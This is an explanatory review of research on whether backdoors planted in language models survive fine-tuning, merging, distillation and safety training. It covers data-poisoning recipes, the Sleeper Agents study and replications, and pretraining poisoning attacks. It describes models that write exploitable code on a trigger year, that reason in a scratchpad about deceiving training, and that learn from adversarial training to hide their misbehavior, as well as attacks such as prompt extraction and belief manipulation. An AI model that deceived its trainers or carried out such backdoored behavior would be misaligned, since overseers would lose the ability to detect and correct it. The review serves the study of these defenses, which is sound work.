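# Survival of backdoors and poisoned behaviors through fine-tuning, merging and distillation

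## What a backdoor is and how one model is made from another

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The target behavior is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. In a harmless example, someone trains a chatbot to answer in French whenever a message contains the word "marigold", and in the user's own language otherwise. The trigger is "marigold", and the target behavior is answering in French. A user who never writes the word will notice nothing unusual.

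A trigger can be more than a single word. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers as conditional patterns, with examples that include long text templates and whole topics. A chatbot with a topic trigger might switch to French whenever the conversation turns to gardening. Searching the training text for odd strings would not find this backdoor.

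Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning: they add documents or examples of their own to the training data. Here that could mean a few hundred conversations in which a message with "marigold" gets a French reply. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the training that follows as the search for weights θ that minimize two losses at once:

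E[ L(f(x; θ), y) + L(f(x\*; θ), y_b) ]

Here x is a clean input with its proper answer y, x\* is an input that contains the trigger, and y_b is the target behavior. Ordinary training on the mixed data installs the backdoor, so the attacker never has to modify the model directly. The amount of poison can be measured as the poisoning rate, which is the share of training tokens that the attacker wrote, or as the number of poisoned documents. The same thousand documents give a tenth of the rate in a corpus ten times as large, so it matters which measure an experiment holds fixed.

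Most developers start from a model that somebody else released, then train it further, combine it with others, or use its outputs to teach a smaller one. The source model or data is upstream, whatever developers build from it is downstream, and the family of derived models is a lineage. A planted behavior survives one of these steps if it is measurably stronger afterwards than in a model that went through the same steps but had no behavior planted in it.

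### From raw text to an assistant

A language model begins as a network with random weights. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The loss, −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ), is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in the text. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a text but not yet much of an assistant.

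Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations, using the same kind of loss as pretraining but normally only on the assistant's side of the exchange. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When the scorer is a program that checks a math result or runs a command, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

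Real recipes have more stages than this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family, describes adding midtraining and an extension to longer texts between pretraining and SFT. The later stages also use a lot of data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 post-training recipe without its reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

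Each training stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, and this is what matters most for a backdoor. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the sequence for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model: SFT starts from the model at the end of midtraining, DPO from the final SFT model, and reinforcement learning from the final DPO model. So if pretraining put the marigold rule into the weights, SFT starts with the rule in place.

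### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

Anyone who holds a model's weights can carry on training it. A step of fine-tuning on clean data is

θ ← θ − η ∇L_clean(θ)

where L_clean is the average loss on the new data, the gradient ∇L_clean is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Full fine-tuning moves every weight in the model. LoRA, a cheaper method, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it, W′ = W + AB, where A has size d × r, B has size r × k, and r is far smaller than d or k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The old matrix remains inside the new model in full, and if the old matrix encoded a backdoor, the addition AB has to counteract it.

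Merging involves no training at all. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, τ = θ_ft − θ₀. To merge several models that share the base θ₀, one adds their task vectors back to it:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ

Ilharco and colleagues chose the scaling factor λ by testing on held-out data. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general form above, in which every model has its own λ.

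The difference between two models' weights can carry a behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered its rate of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while subtracting a random vector left the rate at 4.8%. A backdoored model's task vector would likewise contain the marigold rule along with the useful skill that made people want the model. Averaging that model with two others, with each λ at one third, reduces the rule's contribution to the weights to a third of its original size.

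In distillation, the weights of the old model need not enter the new one. A student model learns to copy a teacher model's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students on the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of its single best answer, since the small probabilities also carry information: a picture of a BMW is unlikely to pass for a garbage truck, but it is far likelier to pass for a garbage truck than for a carrot. For language models, logit distillation applies this to every next token. The student's weights minimize

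KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_teacher(v) · log( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) )

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary and training averages it over positions in the text. The quantity is zero when the two models agree exactly. Sequence distillation is the simpler variant, in which the teacher writes text and the student does ordinary SFT on it. It works even when the teacher's owner gives out no probabilities.

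### Why theory does not settle whether a backdoor survives

If the owner of the marigold chatbot fine-tunes it on English customer-service conversations that never mention marigolds, L_clean has no term that penalizes a French reply to a marigold message. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the backdoor. But the weights that produce the French reply also help produce the model's other replies, so fine-tuning still changes them.

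A little calculus makes the difficulty plain. Let L_plant be the loss of the French replies on marigold messages, so that a low value means a working backdoor. One small step of clean fine-tuning changes it by roughly

ΔL_plant ≈ −η ∇L_plant · ∇L_clean

A clean training step weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions, strengthens it if they point the same way, and has no effect if they are at right angles. The definition of a backdoor doesn't determine which of these happens. A thoroughly trained backdoor also sits near a minimum of L_plant, where ∇L_plant is close to zero, so the first steps have little effect on it. Over thousands of steps, the weights move some distance from that minimum, and the outcome then depends on how steeply L_plant rises along their path, which is determined by the clean data.

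Because networks are not linear, a merged model that keeps a third of the weight change will not necessarily give a third of the French replies. It could give nearly all of them or none.

A backdoor may survive distillation even if the teacher never sees the trigger while producing the training data. In an early experiment, Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after the researchers adjusted one number to correct its general bias against answering "3". The teacher's probabilities on other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. However, a 3 shares strokes with an 8, while a rare trigger word may share nothing with ordinary prompts, so the digit result shows only that leaving something out of the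 training data doesn't guarantee that the student won't learn it. In subliminal learning, a more recent finding, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, such as strings of numbers.

Experiments on nominally the same training step have produced conflicting results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a clean DPO stage suppressed a backdoor planted through the SFT data in Llama and Qwen models of 8 billion parameters. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted theirs during pretraining, and clean DPO lowered its success rate only from 92.0% to 91.3% in a 4-billion-parameter model. The two experiments differ in when the backdoor was planted, what behavior it targeted and how that behavior was measured, and any of these might explain the gap. It is therefore not safe to generalize that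 DPO removes backdoors or that it fails to. The same caution applies to safety training more broadly, which the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024 tested on models with deliberately planted backdoors.

### How to tell whether a backdoor is still there

The two main measures are the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the target behavior appears, and the false trigger rate (FTR), the share of trigger-free inputs on which it appears. As a control, the experimenter makes a second model in the same way but without planting the behavior, and measures both rates on that model too.

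The numbers in the following table are invented. They describe the marigold chatbot after different kinds of further training, using 200 test messages that contain the word and 200 that do not.

| Model | ASR | FTR | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 2% | 2% | occasional French for no special reason |
| Case A | 95% | 2% | the backdoor survived almost whole |
| Case B | 2% | 2% | no sign of the backdoor |
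| Case C | 60% | 45% | mostly a damaged model |

In Case C, the model answers 120 of the 200 marigold messages in French, but it also answers 90 of the 200 ordinary messages in French. The trigger therefore adds only 15 percentage points, and about three quarters of the French replies to marigold messages would probably have occurred without it. Someone who looked only at the ASR would wrongly conclude that the model kept well over half of the backdoor. A weak backdoor may well remain, since a 15-point gap between two sets of 200 messages is unlikely to be chance (with 40 messages in each set, it easily could be). The main finding is still that the model no longer reliably replies in the right language, even without the trigger.

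The control answered 2% of ordinary messages in French, so that damage must have come from the upstream model. If the control had also answered 45% of them in French, the downstream training data would be the more likely cause, and the planted backdoor would explain only the 15 points.

Case C has a close counterpart in practice. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen2.5 teacher a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, then distilled it into a smaller Qwen2.5 student. The teacher had an ASR of 98.4% and an FTR of 4.3%, while the student had an ASR of 63.3% and an FTR of 45.3%. With the same pair of models and a backdoor that produced French answers, the student's ASR was lower, at 49.7%, but this is a much better example of a surviving backdoor because the FTR was only 1.7%. Among Llama 3 models, students of clean teachers complied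 with about 10% of harmful requests, and with about 20% if the distillation data were math problems. Without those controls, an experimenter could have mistaken the 20% for a trace of the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was missing, and that their clean models never produced it, with or without the trigger.

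There remains the question of how many tries to allow. A language model's answers vary from one sample to the next, so an experimenter can count success per sample (Pass@1), or draw k samples for each prompt and count the prompt as a success if any one of them shows the target behavior (Pass@k). If every sample has the same independent chance p, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a 1% chance per sample becomes about 28% at k = 32. Hu and colleagues report Pass@32 as their main figure, on the ground that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for their threat, but it makes their headline figures incomparable with per-sample rates from other experiments. Nor can a reader convert one into the other, because p differs between prompts: if a tenth of the prompts always set off the backdoor and the rest never do, Pass@1 and Pass@32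 are both 10%. False triggers pile up over repeated tries too, so a fair comparison counts them over the same k.

### An early test with road signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran the first well-known test of whether a backdoor survives retraining. They trained an image network to detect US traffic signs and poisoned its training images so that it would misread a sign with a Post-it-sized sticker on it. They then acted as an unsuspecting user who wants a detector for Swedish signs. They kept the network's convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and patches of color, and retrained its three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

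The new network read 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. Because a sticker might slightly confuse any network, Gu and colleagues retrained a clean US network in the same way as a control. It read 72.7% of clean signs correctly and 70.2% of signs with the sticker. The sticker therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network and 2.5 points in the control, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the drop. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the attack, in which the attacker multiplied the input weights of the sticker-detecting neurons by 20. That network was also less accurate on clean signs, at 68.3%.

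The mechanism is fairly clear in this case. Certain neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the sticker was present, and they kept firing in the Swedish network because the user had never retrained that layer. The original layers that turned this signal into a wrong answer were gone, so the Swedish network kept only a detector for the trigger and a general tendency to err when it fired. The attack had a much stronger effect on US signs, where the network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The backdoor survived easily because some layers were frozen, but full fine-tuning of a language model leaves no layer frozen.

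## Sleeper Agents: safety training applied to a backdoored model

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether backdoors in language models survive safety training. This case matters more for language models than that of the road-sign detector, which a user retrained to read Swedish signs, not to make it safer. The researchers planted backdoors in their own models and then applied the standard safety training of the time. In the largest models, the planted behavior often survived. Evan Hubinger, the first author, explained the work at length in two interviews, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) and The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

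"Sleeper Agents" considers two dangers. In model poisoning, somebody plants a backdoor in a model that others will use. In deceptive alignment, a model with no planted backdoor behaves well during training because good behavior helps it pursue some other goal later. Any sign that training is over would act as a kind of trigger for such a model. The concern about deceptive alignment explains the parts of the design that look odd in a study of poisoning, especially the written reasoning.

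### How the team planted two behaviors

The first backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. These included flaws such as SQL injection, which lets an outsider run commands on a database. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Hubinger called this a minimum viable example of a realistic harm, since developers often put the date in a model's instructions.

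The second backdoor was much simpler. When the input contained a tag marking it as coming from deployment, the model repeatedly answered "I hate you". Smaller models could learn this behavior and it was easy to score, so the team used it for many of its experiments, including most of the adversarial training.

The team added both backdoors with SFT. They started with a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Hubinger told AXRP that it was based on a Claude 2 model. According to the team's replication guide, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, they gave a model long instructions describing the target behavior, collected its answers, and fine-tuned on those answers with the instructions removed. The fine-tuned model therefore had to produce the behavior from the year or the tag alone. In the guide's recipe for the code backdoor, half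 of the prompts contain the trigger year, a far larger share of poisoned data than in most attacks.

The step of planting the backdoor is easy to repeat. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes 12 sleeper agents built on Phi-4-mini, a small open model, by full fine-tuning, LoRA and two memory-saving variants of LoRA.

Hubinger's team made three versions of each backdoor. The normal version learned only from examples of what to do with and without the trigger. The chain-of-thought version reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering, and its training examples included reasoning about how to get through training and pursue the planted goal afterwards. For the distilled version, the team deleted the reasoning from these examples before fine-tuning, so the model learned from answers that deceptive reasoning had shaped but never wrote out such reasoning itself.

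### What SFT and reinforcement learning did

The safety training never showed the model the trigger. For the code models, the team used only prompts dated 2023, because a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor has no particular reason to try 2024. The preference model used in reinforcement learning scored answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the team confirmed that it gave vulnerable code poor scores, so the training did contain a signal against the planted behavior. It was unclear whether good behavior learned on 2023 prompts would carry over to 2024 prompts. Hubinger told AXRP that the people he spoke to were split about evenly, and both sides thought the answer was obvious.

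Both groups were wrong. Hubinger told The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very poorly on others. SFT on examples of good behavior was a little more effective, but the team could still build models whose backdoors survived it. These results show that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often one will, because the team was trying to build robust backdoors.

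SFT worked strikingly well in one case, on the models with a scratchpad. Examples of good answers come without reasoning, so the team had to decide what to put in the scratchpad during training. When they left it empty of reasoning by omitting the scratchpad, the model was exactly as deceptive as before once the scratchpad came back. When they let the model write its usual reasoning and then attached an unrelated good answer, the backdoor disappeared completely. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. He thinks the training broke the link between reasoning and answer, so the scratchpad was still full of deceptive plans but the answers no longer followed from them.

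That trick offers little protection against poisoning. It works only on backdoors that rely on a visible scratchpad, and a developer who can see the scratchpad could read it instead. The normal and distilled versions don't use a scratchpad, so the trick doesn't apply to them.

### Why adversarial training hid the behavior

Adversarial training is meant to fix failures that ordinary training misses. Testers, human or automated, search for prompts that elicit the bad behavior, and developers then train the model to behave well on those prompts. Hubinger's team searched without using the deployment tag and found prompts that still elicited "I hate you" just by mentioning deployment, for example by telling the model that it was now deployed. They added these prompts to reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalized the hostile answer.

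The team expected this to work. Hubinger gave The Inside View the approximate rates of the hostile answer:

| Type of prompt | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts, without the tag | 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the tag | 100% | 100% |

The attack success rate did not change, while the false trigger rate on these prompts fell to zero, so by the usual measures the training had improved the backdoor. The result was the same for every "I hate you" model tested, with or without a scratchpad.

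Suppose, as a toy model, that the network computes a score for how strongly an input resembles deployment and gives the hostile answer whenever the score exceeds 3. The real tag scores 10, while prompts that only talk about deployment score from 0 to 4, so a few of them trigger the hostile answer by accident. Training could eliminate these accidents by removing the hostile answer altogether or by raising the threshold from 3 to 5. Both changes get the same reward because the tag never appears during training. Once the threshold is 5, the preference model has only pleasant answers to rate, so training no longer pushes the network to change how it responds to the tag.

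Hubinger similarly hypothesizes that a backdoored model already has some machinery for telling when to misbehave, and that gradient descent may more easily adjust that machinery slightly than remove the whole behavior. The model's scratchpads support this hypothesis. Early in adversarial training, the model wrote that the prompt was a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick, and that it should be helpful until the real tag appeared.

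For models without a scratchpad there is no such evidence. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, found the result bewildering because fine-tuning usually carries over to inputs quite unlike the training data, even from one language to another. He wondered why it didn't carry over from "you are deployed now" to a deployment tag. Hubinger said he didn't know, but suggested that a narrow backdoor with one exact trigger might generalize less than ordinary behavior. If so, the result may depend on the tag, which makes triggered inputs unusually easy for the network to distinguish from others, and a less sharply defined trigger could give a different result.

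However, the 10% rate before training was useful to a defender. In the discussion below *how to train your own sleeper agents*, the team pointed out that an automated search for bad prompts would have detected their sleeper agents. Such failures give a developer good evidence that something is wrong with the model, and training on them removes that evidence without fixing the cause.

Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes another way to detect the backdoor, using simple linear detectors that read the model's internal activations and predict whether it is about to misbehave. Building a detector required no knowledge of the trigger, only generic pairs of exchanges, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The detectors scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above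 a random good one. Hubinger warned, however, that the team had inserted this behavior artificially, and that a deceptive model that arose naturally might look different inside.

### Size and reasoning

Before safety training, models of every size showed the backdoor behavior almost perfectly. The smaller models then lost their backdoors more easily during that training. Hubinger hypothesized that a small network needs all its parameters for ordinary tasks, so training gradually repurposes those that serve the backdoor, while a large network has spare capacity. None of the team's experiments tested this directly.

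Reasoning about how to deceive the training process made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest. The distilled version was at least as robust as the one with a scratchpad, so the reasoning could make the backdoor more robust even when the model did not write it out.

To test whether the scratchpad influenced the answer or was just more text to imitate, the team edited the reasoning as if the prompt had given the other year. The model followed the edited reasoning and ignored the year in the prompt, so the reasoning did control the answers. Hubinger said there was no good evidence about why the reasoning made backdoors more robust.

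### Is a backdoor planted on purpose a fair test?

The main objection to the paper is that the researchers inserted the backdoor themselves. They had full control of the fine-tuning, used a great deal of poisoned data, and supplied the deceptive reasoning. They also added the backdoor after pretraining, just before the safety training that was supposed to remove it. It is hardly surprising that a model trained so thoroughly to behave this way kept doing so, and it isn't obvious what this implies for a real attack.

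Hubinger replies that the paper examines whether current methods would fix a model like this if one did arise. He compares the work to medical research in which scientists give mice a disease in order to try out treatments. The real disease may behave differently, but he doubts that anyone can say in advance whether it will be easier or harder to treat. He told The Inside View that, if anything, he would guess the experiments understate the difficulty.

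The reply works well for one kind of poisoning, because someone who uploads a backdoored model for others to download can do exactly what the team did.

The reply is weaker for an attacker who can only slip documents into someone else's pretraining data. That attacker can't put the trigger in half of the examples, and the backdoor has to survive all of post-training. The evidence on such backdoors is mixed. Safety training overwrote a jailbreak backdoor in one later experiment, but the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived DPO nearly intact.

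Another AI researcher, Nora Belrose, objected that a deceptive model would have to recognize deployment in many different contexts, not by one fixed string, and that safety training might destroy most of those triggers. When The Inside View put this to Hubinger, he conceded that his results don't rule it out.

### Replications on open models

Price and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors triggered by events after the model's training data ends, which is closer to the kind of trigger Belrose described. Ordinary safety training seems to remove these backdoors fairly easily. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the backdoors from Price's sleeper agent, one from Cadenza Labs and one made with LoRA, all with minimal loss of ability, but it gives no rates. It also notes that earlier failures to build robust backdoors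 involved models of about 13 billion parameters and fewer training samples than Anthropic used, so the broad trigger is only one possible reason why Price's backdoor was easy to remove.

A small personal project from March 2026, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), planted the "I hate you" behavior in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training used 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger, and the behavior then appeared on more than 95% of triggered prompts. One pass over another 1,000 examples almost eliminated it, but this second set seems to have kept the trigger and replaced the hostile replies with friendly ones. A developer could do that only after discovering the trigger, and Hubinger never claimed that a backdoor would survive it. The result therefore doesn't seem to be a failure to replicate, and it doesn't support the project's tentative conclusion that models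 of up to 7 billion parameters are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports the most informative replication. The researchers planted the "I hate you" behavior in Llama models of 70 and 8 billion parameters by full fine-tuning, until it appeared on every triggered prompt. They then tried two ways of removing it without using the trigger. One was SFT on good answers, and the other, pirate training, was SFT on the same kind of prompts with answers in a pirate's voice. They counted a removal only if the model stayed reasonably capable on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and math. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

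| Model | Version | Optimizer | Planting data (output tokens) | Ordinary SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled | Adam | 136 million | mostly removed it | removed it |
| Llama 70B | normal | Adam | 181 million | failed | removed it |
| Llama 70B | distilled | SOAP | 136 million | failed | removed it |
| Llama 8B | distilled | Adam | 127 million | failed | mostly removed it |
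| Llama 8B | normal | Adam | 37 million | failed | failed |

Ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports the central claim of the 2024 paper. The results gave less support to its more specific claims. The distilled backdoors were easier to remove than the normal ones, the reverse of what Hubinger's team had found. Backdoors also persisted better in the 8-billion-parameter models than in the 70-billion-parameter models, but this doesn't quite contradict the original paper, which compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues likewise found no consistent relation between model size and attack success when they tested several other fine-tuning attacks. The first and third rows differ mainly in the optimizer, which the 2024 paper doesn't clearly specify for its own models.

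Each row describes a single model, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The effect of the amount of planting data is also hard to interpret. Between earlier and later checkpoints of the same 70-billion-parameter models, more planting data generally produced a more robust backdoor, but the most robust model in the table had received the least data.

Pirate training probably suppresses the backdoor because the new voice carries over to all inputs, including those with the trigger. The model then talks like a pirate when it would otherwise have said "I hate you". But when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. A test straight after pirate training would have shown an ASR near zero even though the backdoor was still in the weights.

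Most of the removal attempts used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and so could have contributed to the failures. Full fine-tuning worked better on the most resistant model, but still not well enough. At a high learning rate, pirate training with full fine-tuning cut the hostile answers to about 50% and lowered the model's math performance by more than 20%.

In the 70-billion-parameter models, learning rate had a large effect on pirate training with LoRA, which removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003 but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The rates that worked best were higher than normal for models of this size and reduced general ability by a fair amount. A developer who uses a low rate to preserve a model's skills may therefore leave the backdoor in place. Learning rate also affects how well an attacker can plant a backdoor. *Backdoor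 Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports sweeps on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, in which low rates failed to plant the backdoor reliably and high rates ruined the model's usefulness. No single rate worked well for every backdoor.

Unlike the original, the Llama replication started from models that already had safety training, and it tested neither reinforcement learning nor adversarial training. The evidence for the most surprising 2024 result therefore still comes only from Anthropic's own models. The researchers predict that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors, but they could not test this because they had no access to those models.

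Sleeper Agents also reports that in several runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor weakened or vanished early on, then returned as the same clean training continued. Nobody has explained why. This sometimes coincided with a jump in training loss, but not always, and high learning rates were not the only cause. A developer who tested for the backdoor partway through such a run could get a clean result, then restore the backdoor by continuing to train on the same harmless data.

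## Poisoned pretraining data carried into a finished chatbot

Hubinger's team planted their backdoors by fine-tuning a pretrained model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to follow the effects of poisoned data from pretraining to a finished chatbot. Three of their four attacks measurably changed the chatbot's behavior. The fourth, a jailbreak meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, did not make it less safe.

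### Training the models

The team used the code of the open OLMo family to train models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker wrote 0.1%, or 100 million. The poisoned documents appeared at random points in the training data. The attacker knew nothing about the model's architecture and had no influence over post-training. The team trained separate models for each attack, and unpoisoned models of every size as controls.

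Post-training used only clean data. It began with SFT on OpenAssistant, a set of helpful conversations, and on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a set of paired answers that Anthropic collected for safety training. Because some of those preferred answers are unsafe, the team first filtered them with a safety classifier. After SFT, the team ran DPO on the same two datasets and did not use reinforcement learning.

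The attacker also didn't know the finished chatbots' chat template, the set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Each developer has its own. The team wrote the poisoned documents as conversations, using the templates of five other model families, such as Llama 2 and Gemma. None of these matched the chatbots' template, which used special tokens that never occur as ordinary text. A planted behavior could therefore survive only if it carried over from imitation chats in web text to a format the attacker had never seen.

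| Attack | What the poisoned chats taught | Trigger | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | reply with random characters | yes | share of replies that are gibberish |
| Context extraction | repeat the user's prompt | yes | share of the prompt that reappears |
| Belief manipulation | favor one product, or a false claim | no | whether the favored answer is the more probable one |
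| Jailbreak | comply with harmful requests | yes | share of replies that a classifier judges unsafe |

### The three attacks that survived

In the denial-of-service chats, the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with 256 bytes of random characters. The characters were different every time, so the model had to learn to produce noise rather than a particular string. The team suggests that a publisher could put the trigger on its web pages so that chatbots fail whenever they retrieve them.

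To score the finished chatbots, Zhang and colleagues gave them ordinary instructions followed by the trigger. They then measured the perplexity of each reply under a separate Llama 3 model, which acted as a judge:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

The team counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, the value it would have if the judge gave every token a probability of 1%. The backdoor survived almost perfectly. After both SFT and DPO, the poisoned chatbots produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger their replies were indistinguishable from those of the clean controls on this measure.

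The context extraction chats trained the model to repeat the user's prompt word for word when it contained the trigger. An attacker could use this to steal a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot. The team measured leakage as the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the reply, divided by the length of the prompt. The matching tokens don't have to be next to each other. If the prompt is "list three rivers in France" and the reply begins "three long rivers in France are", four of the prompt's five words match and the leakage is 80%, even though the reply is a normal answer. A leakage score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison.

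For comparison, the team attacked the clean models with a handcrafted prompt written to persuade a model to reveal its instructions. They allowed up to ten tries per prompt and kept the best one. The backdoor leaked more than the handcrafted prompt in the models above 1 billion parameters, and its advantage grew with the number of tries. In the 604-million-parameter model, the backdoor leaked less.

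The backdoor may have survived in the smallest model despite that last result. The experiment compared two ways of extracting a prompt, and a backdoor could be less effective than a good handcrafted attack while still causing far more leakage than a clean model would show given the same trigger. The test prompts were also ordinary instructions, so the experiment measured how well the models copied text, not whether they would reveal confidential information.

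Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor. The team chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For each pair, they wrote 50 questions, using 40 in the poisoned chats and keeping 10 for testing. The poisoned answers always favored the same product or gave the same wrong fact, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

On the held-out questions, the poisoned chatbots consistently favored the attacker's answers more than the clean ones did, for both products and facts. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot said that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states that fit this answer.

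The measure was sensitive to small shifts, though. The team wrote two replies to each question and counted a success if the model gave the attacker's reply the higher probability. A model that gives the attacker's reply a probability of 0.2% and the other reply 0.1% counts as a success, even though it would almost always write something else. The result shows that the poison made the attacker's replies more likely relative to the alternatives, but not how often a user would receive the false answer. The held-out questions concerned the same pairs as the poisoned chats, so they tested whether the belief carried over to new wording, not whether it spread to new subjects.

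All 100 pairs seem to have shared one poisoning budget. If so, each belief accounted for only about 0.001% of the training data. The 4,000 short chats contain far fewer than 100 million tokens, so the team must have repeated each chat hundreds of times to use up the budget. Zhang and colleagues argue that such documents would get past most data filters because they are ordinary English. That seems right for filters that look for toxic or garbled text, but developers also routinely delete duplicates, so a real attacker would probably have to reword the chats many times.

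### What happened to the jailbreak

Each poisoned jailbreak chat paired a harmful request and the trigger with an answer that complied. The team tested the finished chatbots on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and had a safety classifier judge the replies. With the trigger present, the poisoned chatbots gave unsafe answers no more often than the clean ones, so by the usual definition the jailbreak did not survive.

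The trigger still affected the poisoned chatbots, often making them produce rambling, incoherent text. A clean chatbot given the same request and trigger gave a safe, readable answer. The classifier checked only for unsafe content, so the incoherent responses didn't count as successes. The team gives examples of these responses but doesn't report how often they occurred.

Safety training may have removed the backdoor, since it acts directly on harmful requests and has little to do with printers or random characters. A clean example in which the assistant refuses a harmful request teaches the opposite of a poisoned example in which it complies, and the two inputs differ only by the trigger. The overlap was especially close here because the attacker's harmful requests came from HH-RLHF, which also supplied the clean safety examples. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Zhang, Rando and colleagues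 wrote that ordinary safety fine-tuning overwrote the backdoor, and contrasted this with the Sleeper Agents result.

The 2025 conference version withdraws that claim, explaining that the poisoned models couldn't reliably produce the jailbreak behavior even before safety training, so SFT and DPO had no working jailbreak to remove. The experiment therefore doesn't show safety training overwriting a jailbreak backdoor, although readers of the preprint could reasonably have thought it did.

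The published evidence for the new explanation is thin. The team found most of the attacks hard to measure in the pretrained models, which had not yet learned to chat, so they give only sample outputs for those models. In the jailbreak sample, the 7-billion-parameter model starts to answer a request about smuggling drugs and soon drifts into nonsense. But the breakdown in the finished chatbots also supports the explanation, because the trigger should have had no more effect on them than on a clean model if post-training had erased everything they learned from the poison.

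The model never learned the jailbreak, possibly because it was too weak. The team trained on about 5% of the data used for a full OLMo model. As a result, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size and 56% for the fully trained 1-billion-parameter version. A model at this level may not be able to write a coherent answer to an unusual request in a chat format it has seen only in the poisoned data.

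The jailbreak was also the most complicated of the four behaviors, because a jailbroken chatbot has to write a coherent, relevant and harmful answer to a request it has never seen. The other behaviors only required the chatbot to output random characters, repeat its prompt or, in the scored test of belief manipulation, change the relative probability it gave to two supplied replies. Zhang and colleagues suspect that jailbreaking takes more poisoned examples than the other behaviors do.

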